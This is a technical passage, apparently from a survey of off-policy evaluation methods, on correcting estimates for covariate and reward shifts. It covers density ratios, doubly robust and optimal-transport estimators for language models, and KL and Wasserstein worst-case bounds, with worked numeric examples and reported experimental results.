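Suppose young users make 80% of the logged visits and old users 20%. Under the evaluation policy, young users click at a rate of 0.10 and old users at 0.02. The policy's value in the logged period is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084

Then the share of young users falls to 40%, while each group behaves as before. The value becomes

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.052

To correct for this, the analyst multiplies each importance weight by a density ratio, which is the share of a context in the new population divided by its share in the old one:

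d(x) = p_later(x) / p_log(x)

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ d(xᵢ) wᵢ rᵢ

The ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for young users and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for old users. In a log of 10,000 visits, the importance-weighted clicks total about 800 for young users and 40 for old users. The corrected estimate is (0.5 × 800 + 3 × 40) / 10,000 = 0.052.

The proof works like the one for IPW. The ratio cancels p_log and leaves p_later, just as the importance weight cancels μ and leaves π. The proof requires the average reward q(x, a) to be the same in both periods.

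The correction can change a decision. If the old policy earns 0.06 from each group, the new policy is ahead by 0.024 with the logged period's mix but behind by 0.008 with the new mix.

### A doubly robust version

With two groups, an analyst can find the ratio by counting. With dozens of features, they have to estimate it. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this and how precise the result can be. Their method needs a log of contexts, actions and rewards, plus a sample of contexts from the new population. It rests on three main assumptions:

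- The same action in the same context brings the same distribution of rewards in both populations. (An appendix shows that the same average is enough to identify the policy's value.)
- Neither the density ratio nor the importance weight exceeds some fixed limit, so every context and action that matters later also occurs in the log.
- The log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the reward.

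They first derive an efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any estimator in a broad class can reach in large samples. Written in terms of the two sample sizes, it is

variance ≥ (1/n_log) E_log[d² w² σ²] + (1/n_later) Var_later[v]

Here σ² is the variance of the reward for a given context and action, and v(x) is the evaluation policy's average reward in context x. The first term comes from the noise in the logged rewards, which the two weights magnify. The second comes from having only a sample of the new population, and it is zero if the analyst knows the new mix exactly.

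Suppose the log in the example has 10,000 visits and the two policies are identical, so that w is always 1. The bound on the standard error is 0.0045 with 100 new visitors and 0.0023 with 10,000, and further visitors hardly reduce it. Old users make only a fifth of the logged visits but account for two thirds of the first term, because their weight of 3 is squared.

The proposed estimator reaches this bound in large samples if its fitted models are accurate enough:

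(1/n_log) Σᵢ d̂(xᵢ) ŵᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) + (1/n_later) Σⱼ Σₐ π(a | xⱼ) q̂(xⱼ, a)

The second sum applies the reward model to the new visitors, and the first uses the log to correct the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts a click rate of 0.08 for everyone, the second sum is 0.08. In the log, young users produced 160 more weighted clicks than the model predicted and old users 120 fewer, so the correction is (0.5 × 160 − 3 × 120) / 10,000 = −0.028, and the estimate is 0.052. Without the density ratio, the correction would be +0.004 and the estimate would be 0.084, the value for the original mix of visitors.

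The estimator converges to the policy's true value if either the reward model or the product of the two weights is correct. In ordinary OPE, a firm that recorded its logging probabilities automatically meets the second condition, but here it may not, because it still has to estimate the density ratio. Kato and colleagues also fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another, in rotation, which lets them use flexible methods such as random forests without losing the estimator's theoretical guarantees.

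### Estimating the ratio

The obvious way to estimate the ratio is to estimate each population's density and divide one by the other. This is unstable, since a small error in a denominator near zero becomes an enormous error in the ratio. Kato and colleagues instead fit the ratio directly, choosing the function s(x) that minimises

½ × (average of s² over the log) − (average of s over the new contexts) + a penalty for complexity

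Apart from the penalty and a constant, this expression equals half the mean squared difference between s and the true ratio, but the analyst can compute it without knowing that ratio. For the two groups, it is ½(0.8 s_young² + 0.2 s_old²) − (0.4 s_young + 0.6 s_old), and setting its derivatives to zero again gives s_young = 0.5 and s_old = 3.

Even the direct approach is difficult with many features. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that ordinary OPE avoids this problem by assuming that the distribution of contexts is fixed. It then requires only the ratio of action probabilities, and there are usually far fewer actions than possible contexts.

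### Results on classification data

Kato and colleagues tested the estimators on three classification datasets converted into bandit problems. They used 800 examples from each dataset, with about 70% assigned to the log and 30% to the new population. The probability of each assignment depended on five of the features. The evaluation policy followed a trained classifier 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. The logging policies followed the same classifier less often. The table shows mean squared errors over 20 repetitions.

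| Dataset | Random choices in the log | Doubly robust | IPW, ratio fitted directly | IPW, two separate densities | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatImage | 30% | 0.107 | 0.045 | 67 | 0.042 |
| SatImage | 60% | 0.096 | 0.093 | 75 | 0.134 |
| SatImage | 100% | 0.154 | 0.022 | 58 | 0.336 |
| Vehicle | 30% | 0.029 | 0.568 | 218,390 | 0.038 |
| Vehicle | 60% | 0.019 | 0.576 | 329,826 | 0.095 |
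| Vehicle | 100% | 0.037 | 0.233 | 173,604 | 0.213 |
| PenDigits | 30% | 0.118 | 0.052 | 1,074 | 0.083 |
| PenDigits | 60% | 0.110 | 0.056 | 1,328 | 0.220 |
| PenDigits | 100% | 0.314 | 0.116 | 231 | 0.503 |

The fifth column confirms that dividing two estimated densities can produce large errors. The doubly robust estimator had the lowest error in only three of the nine rows, all from one dataset, although Kato and colleagues write that it generally outperforms the others. IPW with a directly fitted ratio had the lowest error in five. The case for the doubly robust estimator is that its worst result, 0.314, was much better than the other methods' worst results.

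These are large errors. If a correct classification earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as is usual in such conversions, always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The doubly robust estimator did worse than that in the last row, and its error there barely changed, to 0.313, when the sample grew from 800 to 1,000. Every method in the comparison accounted for the shift, so the experiment doesn't show how much using the density ratio improved on plain IPW.

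### When responses change too

The density ratio can't correct a reward shift. If young users' click rate also falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the policy's value is 0.032, but the corrected estimate is still 0.052. The correction can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the share of young users falls to 40% while click rates rise to 0.15 for young users and 0.04 for other users. The policy's value is then 0.084, which happens to equal the uncorrected estimate, while the corrected estimate is still 0.052.

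There is good evidence that responses often change along with the population mix. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. They used each site's result to predict results at the others, adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. The adjusted prediction intervals contained the other sites' results less often than they should have, even though the laboratories followed the same procedures as closely as they could. The paper also cites an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

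These studies compare places rather than dates and estimate the effects of treatments rather than the values of policies. A website's visitors this week probably resemble last week's more than students in one country resemble those in another. Still, the finding is a reason to treat a density-ratio correction as partial unless other evidence suggests that responses have stayed the same.

Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standardised scale, responses often changed less than recorded characteristics did. An analyst could therefore use the change in recorded characteristics to judge how much to widen an interval. Jin and colleagues limit this to populations separated by many small, accidental differences, and exclude cases such as a switch from recruiting students to recruiting middle-aged people.

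### Missing contexts and multiplied weights

If the site opens in a new country and the log has a field for country, the log contains no visitors from that country, so their density ratio is undefined. If they make up 10% of the new population, the weighted log represents only the other 90%, and plain IPW in effect counts the new visitors' clicks as zero. The analyst can make the ratio finite by dropping the country field, but this assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both countries. A reward model will still make predictions for the new country, but there is no data from there to check them against.

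Contexts that are rare in the log cause a milder form of the same problem, but it can become severe when the new policy differs from the logging policy. Suppose the logging policy showed banner B to only 1% of old users and the new policy shows it to 90%. For an old user who saw B, the importance weight is 90 and the density ratio is 3, so their product is 270. Of the 2,000 old users in the log, about 20 saw B. If they click at a rate of 0.02, the chance that none of them clicked is about two in three. A single click would add 270/10,000 = 0.027 to the estimate, more than half of the policy's true value of 0.052.

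### Why a date is not one more context

An analyst cannot handle change over time by adding the date to the context and reweighting the log towards next month, because the log has no data from next month, just as it has none from the new country. This is why Shimizu and colleagues match recurring labels instead of dates.

The analyst can make the ratio usable by leaving the date out, but must then assume that responses don't depend on it. They also need to know the new mix of contexts, which they can observe once the new period has begun. Before then, they have to use a projection, such as the share of old users that a marketing campaign is meant to attract, and the estimate is only as good as that projection.

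### Language models and optimal transport

OPE methods can also evaluate language models. The prompt is the context, the model's answer is the action, and a human rating is the reward. Importance weights work badly here because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or parts of words). If each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely under the new model, the answer gets a weight of 0.00004. Also, firms that sell access to their models often don't reveal these probabilities.

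Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid the probabilities altogether. Their method needs answers from an older model with human ratings, answers from the new model without ratings, and an automatic judge that can rate both. It also needs an embedding, which turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The estimate is

(1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(zⱼ) + Σᵢ uᵢ (gᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ))

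The first term is the judge's average rating ĝ of the new model's N answers. The second corrects it by the judge's errors on the older model's answers, where g is the human rating. The weights u come from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Since the method is free to choose the weights, the exact solution is simple. Each new answer goes to the nearest old one, and an old answer's weight is the share of new answers that it receives. (In practice, the researchers use a smoothed version.)

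They tested it on two public collections of human preferences, using five small language models as judges. The policy value is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a pool of opponents. The table gives the mean absolute error when a trained model combined the five judges' ratings.

| New model | True win rate | OTROPE | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge |
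|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | 0.870 | 0.071 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row, though for Claude 3.5 Sonnet its advantage was small compared with a standard deviation of 0.077 over ten repetitions. The tests used 1,400 to 1,600 rated answers and at most 1,080 unrated ones, although the method is meant for cases where ratings are scarce. With 800 rated answers, the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose to 0.045, still below the doubly robust estimator's 0.077.

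The theory gives little reason to trust the method on new cases. It assumes that the judge's errors vary smoothly across the embedding, and one term in its error bound shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of answers and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. The experiments used 128 dimensions, so halving that term would take 2¹²⁸ times as many answers. The simulations used a two-dimensional embedding made from exactly the quantities that determined the rating, which a real user wouldn't know.

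OTROPE corrects policy mismatch. Xiang and colleagues draw the prompts for both models from the same distribution and assume one fixed rating function, so the environment stays fixed. In principle, the weights could also correct for a change in the prompts, because the embedding includes both prompt and answer, but the experiments weren't designed to test this. If raters become more demanding, the old ratings are out of date, and the method can't detect this.

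### What a few new labels add

A small sample of rewards from the new period can show whether responses have changed, which the density ratio can't. Suppose the firm runs the new policy on 1,000 visits and observes a click rate of 0.032, with a standard error of about 0.0056. The corrected estimate from the log is 0.052, with a standard error of 0.0023. The gap of 0.020 is more than three times its standard error, so the change in the mix doesn't fully explain the fall.

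The firm could now discard the log, but if responses have barely changed, this wastes most of its data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Experimental and Historical Data for Policy Evaluation*, take a weighted average instead. They study A/B tests at a ride-hailing company, which last at most two weeks and look for effects of 0.5% to 5%, while the firm has a long history under its existing policy. If the two estimates are independent, the best weight on the new data is

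(b² + Var_old) / (b² + Var_old + Var_new)

where b is the reward shift that remains after the density-ratio correction. The analyst estimates b by the gap between the two estimates. A gap of 0.020 puts 93% of the weight on the new data and gives a combined estimate of 0.033. If the live click rate had been 0.050, the new data would get only 17% and the combined estimate would be 0.052.

The method is least reliable for shifts of moderate size. Suppose responses have lowered the policy's value by 0.010, about one and a half standard errors of the gap. About one time in eight, noise will make the gap look smaller than 0.003, and the formula will give the log almost three quarters of the weight or more. For this reason, Li and colleagues also propose a "pessimistic" version, which sets the weight using a deliberately high estimate of the error from the old data. This version protects against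 moderate shifts but is somewhat less precise when there is no shift.

Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito's estimator, COPE, combines a small labelled log from the target population with larger logs from other places, such as other hospitals or countries. It groups places with similar average rewards, applies density ratios and importance weights to all the logs in the target's group, and uses a reward model to account for the differences between places. As with OPFV, the model has to be right only about those differences. COPE can also evaluate an action that nobody has tried in the target population if someone has tried it elsewhere in the group.

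On watch-time data from Kuaishou, with ten simulated populations and one labelled record per action in the target, COPE's mean squared error was 6.79 times lower than the best alternative's. But the simulated populations differed only in their mix of users and their logging policies. Each user responded to a given video in the same way in every population, so the experiment didn't test whether COPE can handle a change in how users respond.

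## Worst-case bounds for an unknown change

The corrections in the previous section need contexts or rewards from the new period. An analyst who has neither can still bound how low a policy's value could fall by assuming a limit on how much the environment changes. Distributionally robust evaluation computes this bound as the policy's lowest value across all environments within a chosen distance of the logged one.

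### The Kullback-Leibler version

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a possible environment P and the logged environment P_log, it is

D(P ‖ P_log) = Σ P log(P / P_log)

where the sum runs over everything that can happen. The divergence is zero if the two environments are identical, and infinite if P allows something that never happens in P_log. The analyst picks a limit δ, the radius, and considers every P with a divergence of at most δ.

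Suppose a policy had a success rate of 0.50 in the logged period. If the rate falls to 0.40, the divergence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.02. A radius of about 0.02 therefore gives a worst case of about 0.40. The table shows the worst case for other radii, and for policies that always show banner B (0.20) or always show banner A (0.10).

| Radius δ | Logged rate 0.50 | Logged rate 0.20 | Logged rate 0.10 |
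|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.046 |
| 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0 |

For small radii, the drop is roughly the standard deviation of the reward times √(2δ), so a radius four times as large doubles it.

### Searching over one number

Nobody can check every environment one by one. Blanchet and colleagues use a duality result that replaces the search over environments with a search over a single number α:

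V_worst(π) = max over α ≥ 0 of { −α log E_log[w exp(−r/α)] − αδ }

Here w is the usual importance weight and r is the logged reward. The formula works because the worst environment multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(−r/α), which makes low rewards more common. In the example with a rate of 0.50, the best α is about 2.47. A success then gets exp(−1/2.47) ≈ 0.67 times the weight of a failure, which turns an even split into 40% successes and 60% failures. The formula gives 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

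To estimate the bound from a log, the analyst:

1. picks a starting value for α;
2. multiplies each record's importance weight by exp(−r/α);
3. adds up the results and divides by the sum of the importance weights;
4. puts this average into the formula in place of the expectation;
5. adjusts α and repeats until the result stops rising.

The function has a single peak, so Newton's method finds it quickly. The importance weight has to stay outside the exponential. Blanchet and colleagues point out that another estimator puts the weight inside and doesn't converge to the worst case, however long the log is.

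The error in estimating a worst-case bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. If the policy with a rate of 0.50 produced the log, a bound estimated from 10,000 records has a standard error of about 0.005, the same as the ordinary average.

Two papers extend the approach to continuous actions. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) uses IPW, and *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) uses a doubly robust method to set prices. According to the pricing paper, most off-policy methods still have no protection against distribution shift.

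### What the guarantee covers

If the later environment lies within the radius, the policy's value is at least V_worst, apart from estimation error. The guarantee covers context shifts, reward shifts and mixtures of the two, and the analyst doesn't need to know which will happen. It doesn't cover larger changes. When banner B's click rate fell from 0.20 to 0.08, the divergence was about 0.055, so a radius of 0.02 would have given a lower bound of 0.124, which was too high.

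The bound is also a poor guide to choosing between policies when the reward is yes or no. The worst case then depends only on the logged success rate and the radius, and a higher logged rate gives a higher worst case unless both worst cases are zero. The table therefore never ranks A above B, although A earned 0.10 in the second week and B earned 0.08. The calculation does not account for this because it uses a separate worst-case environment for each policy, while the firm will face only one environment, in which B's success rate may have changed and A's may not have.

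### Simulations and Michigan voters

Blanchet and colleagues mainly tested policies they trained to have a high worst-case value. In a simulation with three actions, they trained policies for a radius of 0.2. With 500 training records, the robust policy's worst-case value was 0.100, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary policy. With 2,500 records, the figures were 0.117 and 0.114.

Across 100 test sets shifted at random by the same distance, the robust policy's lowest value was 0.246, more than twice its worst-case value of 0.117. A typical change can therefore do much less harm than the worst change of the same size.

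Their real data come from an experiment before Michigan's August 2006 primary, with 180,002 voters in 101 cities. Each household received either no letter or one of four letters urging people to vote, the strongest of which showed neighbours' voting records. The reward was 1 for voting and 0 for not voting, minus a cost of 0.30 to 0.38 for the action. For each city, the researchers learned policies from the other 100 cities and used IPW to estimate the values of those policies in that city.

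| Policy | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.036 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.022 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.022 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.019 |
| Robust, radius 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.020 |

The robust policies did better than the ordinary policy in the worst cities, and the researchers describe their average value as comparable. But at a radius of 0.4, the example policy they show sends almost nobody a letter, because sending no letter has the least variable reward.

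Differences in noise may also explain part of the improvement, because a policy with less noisy estimates will have fewer very low scores even if its true values are no better. More than half of the voters got no letter, so their records have an importance weight of 1.8, while records of any particular letter have a weight of 9. In a city of average size, the IPW estimate has a standard error of about 0.015 for a policy that sends no letters and 0.034 for one that sends everyone a letter.

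The test also concerns differences between cities in a single election, not changes over time. It compares policies with one another, so it doesn't show how often a city's value fell below the bound calculated in advance.

### Outcomes missing from the log

No distribution in a KL set can give positive probability to something that has zero probability in the logged environment. If a treatment succeeded for every logged patient, its estimated worst-case success rate is 1, whatever the radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) gives a similar example with ages. If the logged patients are all aged 55 and the new hospital's patients are all aged 60, the divergence is infinite, although the two groups are probably much alike.

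They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the lowest cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. With squared distance as the cost, turning a success (1) into a failure (0) costs 1 per unit of probability. A radius of 0.10 can therefore lower a success rate of 0.50 to 0.40 at worst, and a rate of 1 to 0.90.

The method requires more information than the KL version. The analyst has to list every possible context and outcome, including those not in the log, and say how far apart they are. The calculation is also slower, because it has to search for the most harmful place to move each logged point.

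Shen and colleagues tested the method on a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients. From the training data, they removed half of the patients who weren't fully conscious, so the test data had a larger share of severe cases. The reward is a cost, so the worst-case bound is an upper bound. The average cost of a random policy was 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data.

| Method | Radii | Upper bounds |
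|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, linear program | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.53, 0.61, 0.79 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed | 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.59, 0.76, 1.05 |
| KL, separate sets for contexts and costs | 0.01, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.30, 0.374, 0.74 |

All the Wasserstein bounds held, but they were 39% to 176% above the true cost. The KL bound failed at the two smaller radii, but at 0.1 it missed the true cost by only 0.006, so a slightly larger radius would have given a valid bound much closer to it than any of the Wasserstein bounds. The radii of the two methods aren't comparable, so we learn more from the result about the choice of radius than about which distance is better.

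### Letting only some parts change

*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) uses expert knowledge to make the bound less cautious. An expert names the variables that may change, such as patients' ages, and the method keeps everything else as it was in the log. The tested version limits how much more common any group can become.

In the earlier log, 80% of users are young (click rate 0.10) and 20% are old (0.02). If no group's share can more than double, the worst case is 40% old users, which gives a click rate of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068, compared with 0.084 in the log. If the analyst applies the same limit to whole records, including whether the user clicked, visits without a click can make up the entire population, and the bound is zero.

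The narrower set is useful only if the expert names the right variables and a large enough limit. In the previous section, the share of old users tripled and the policy's value fell to 0.052. A change in how young users respond could also take the value below 0.068.

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of set in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where a patient's discharge earns 1 and death earns −1. The ordinary estimate of a policy's value was −0.037. Allowing every part of the patient's state to change gave a worst-case bound of −0.939, close to the value of −1 if every patient died. Allowing only the behaviour of glucose levels to change gave a less cautious bound of −0.662. They didn't compare either bound with the policy's value in a changed environment.

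One comparison of the two sets used records of 5,528 patients on the blood thinner warfarin and changed the racial mix of the test patients. The narrower set predicted a dosing policy's accuracy much better than the broad set, which had a mean squared error of about 0.7. In a simulation, the broad set did better when the shift was large.

### Robust regression

The robust regression of Guo and colleagues applies worst-case reasoning to the reward model. It chooses predictions that do well under the least favourable rewards consistent with certain averages in the log. These predictions rely on the logged data where the log has many similar records, and revert to a preset guess where it has few.

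Using the method requires knowing which contexts will occur in the new period. It also assumes that the average reward for each action in a given context stays the same. It therefore helps with poor overlap and context shift, but not with changes in reward, such as when visitors tire of a banner. The estimate it produces is cautious but is not a lower bound.

Guo and colleagues tested it on nine classification datasets. With policy mismatch alone, their methods were the most accurate in over 90% of 360 conditions. With context shift as well, they report that their methods were the most accurate in over 72% of 1,260 conditions. Their counts give 78% when the density ratio was known and 68% when they had to estimate it. When they estimated the ratio, the version that ignored the context shift came first 690 times and the version that corrected for it only 161 times, so estimating the ratio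 apparently did more harm than ignoring the shift.

Their comparison also included a KL worst-case estimator. They scored it by its squared distance from the true value, which penalises a method designed to give low estimates.

### Is the radius arbitrary?

The bound depends largely on the choice of radius. For banner B, the bound is 0.161 with a radius of 0.005 and 0.060 with a radius of 0.08, and a single week's log is not enough to choose between them. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure". A manager may reasonably ignore a bound that is near zero for every policy.

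One way to choose the radius is to calibrate it on past changes. In the voting study, the researchers made 100 random 80/20 splits of the training cities and estimated the divergence between the two groups in each. The estimate was below 0.2 in about 90 of them. An analyst with a long log could compare successive months in the same way.

However, a radius of 0.2 allows turnout to fall from 30% to 5%. The radius is this large partly because it includes differences in age, household size and voting history, whether or not they affect the reward. Measuring only the divergence between distributions of a policy's reward can only give a smaller radius, which would still have covered the past changes in the policy's average reward. With either method, a radius estimated from a year with little change will be too small for a year with large changes.

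Shen and colleagues took their radius of 0.03 from a split of the training data. They treat it as a minimum because it reflects only chance differences between samples from one population.

Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating the loss of value as an insurance premium. The firm decides how much value it would give up for protection and picks the largest radius that keeps the loss within that limit. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the firm's limit is unrelated to how much its customers will change.

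When there is a specific decision to make, it is more useful to report the smallest change that would reverse it. If A's click rate stays at 0.10, B remains the better choice until its rate halves from 0.20 to 0.10, a divergence of 0.037. Few managers have a view on whether 0.037 is large, but they may know whether a banner's click rate has ever halved within a week. The analyst doesn't have to choose a radius, though someone still has to judge how likely such a fall is.

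### "Out-of-sample" guarantees

The title of Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, could suggest protection against later changes. "Out of sample" here means a new person from the same population. The method finds a limit ℓ such that the next person's loss L under the new policy satisfies

P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is now the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. This holds for any sample size, and it concerns one person's outcome rather than the average.

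This method is robust to errors in the model of the past policy. If doctors chose treatments partly for reasons the records don't show, the estimated logging probabilities are wrong. Ek and colleagues assume that the true odds of each action differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Γ. For an action with an estimated probability of 0.5 and Γ = 2, the true probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the weight lies between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2. The method uses the least favourable weights in this range.

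They applied it to a survey of 1,107 Americans, comparing people who ate a lot of fish with people who ate little. Under a policy of high consumption, the average mercury level in women's blood would be about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guidance value of 8 for women of child-bearing age. But if the model of who eats fish was correct, the method could certify only that about 80% of women would stay below 8, and if Γ was 3, only about 50%. For low consumption, it could certify about 95% in both cases. They recommend reporting results for a range of Γ, up to the largest value that still gives an informative limit.

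The paper assumes that only the policy differs between the past and target distributions. The population and the link from actions to losses stay the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes in either over time. A banner site that knows its logging probabilities exactly can set Γ = 1, but the guarantee will still fail if visitors tire of banner B.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods also give guarantees about single outcomes. They use the errors of past predictions to build an interval that contains the next outcome with a stated probability. Such intervals are rarely useful for clicks. If 19% of visitors click, a 90% interval has to include both "click" and "no click".

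Recent work applies these methods to new policies but mostly corrects for policy mismatch. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, described in the thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), assumes that the context distribution stays the same. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses rejection sampling, which discards some of the logged records so that the ones it keeps resemble data from the new policy. The intervals are valid in finite samples but wider because the method discards data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) extends such intervals to sequential problems without a fixed end. Its inputs are a log, a policy and a starting state, so it has no data on how later responses may differ.

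Some conformal methods allow for a changed environment. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes methods that adjust after a shift has begun from methods that reweight the data in advance. The reweighting methods need a density ratio or another measure of how the old and new distributions differ. According to the paper, these quantities are hard to evaluate, especially with many variables, and this has held back practical use.
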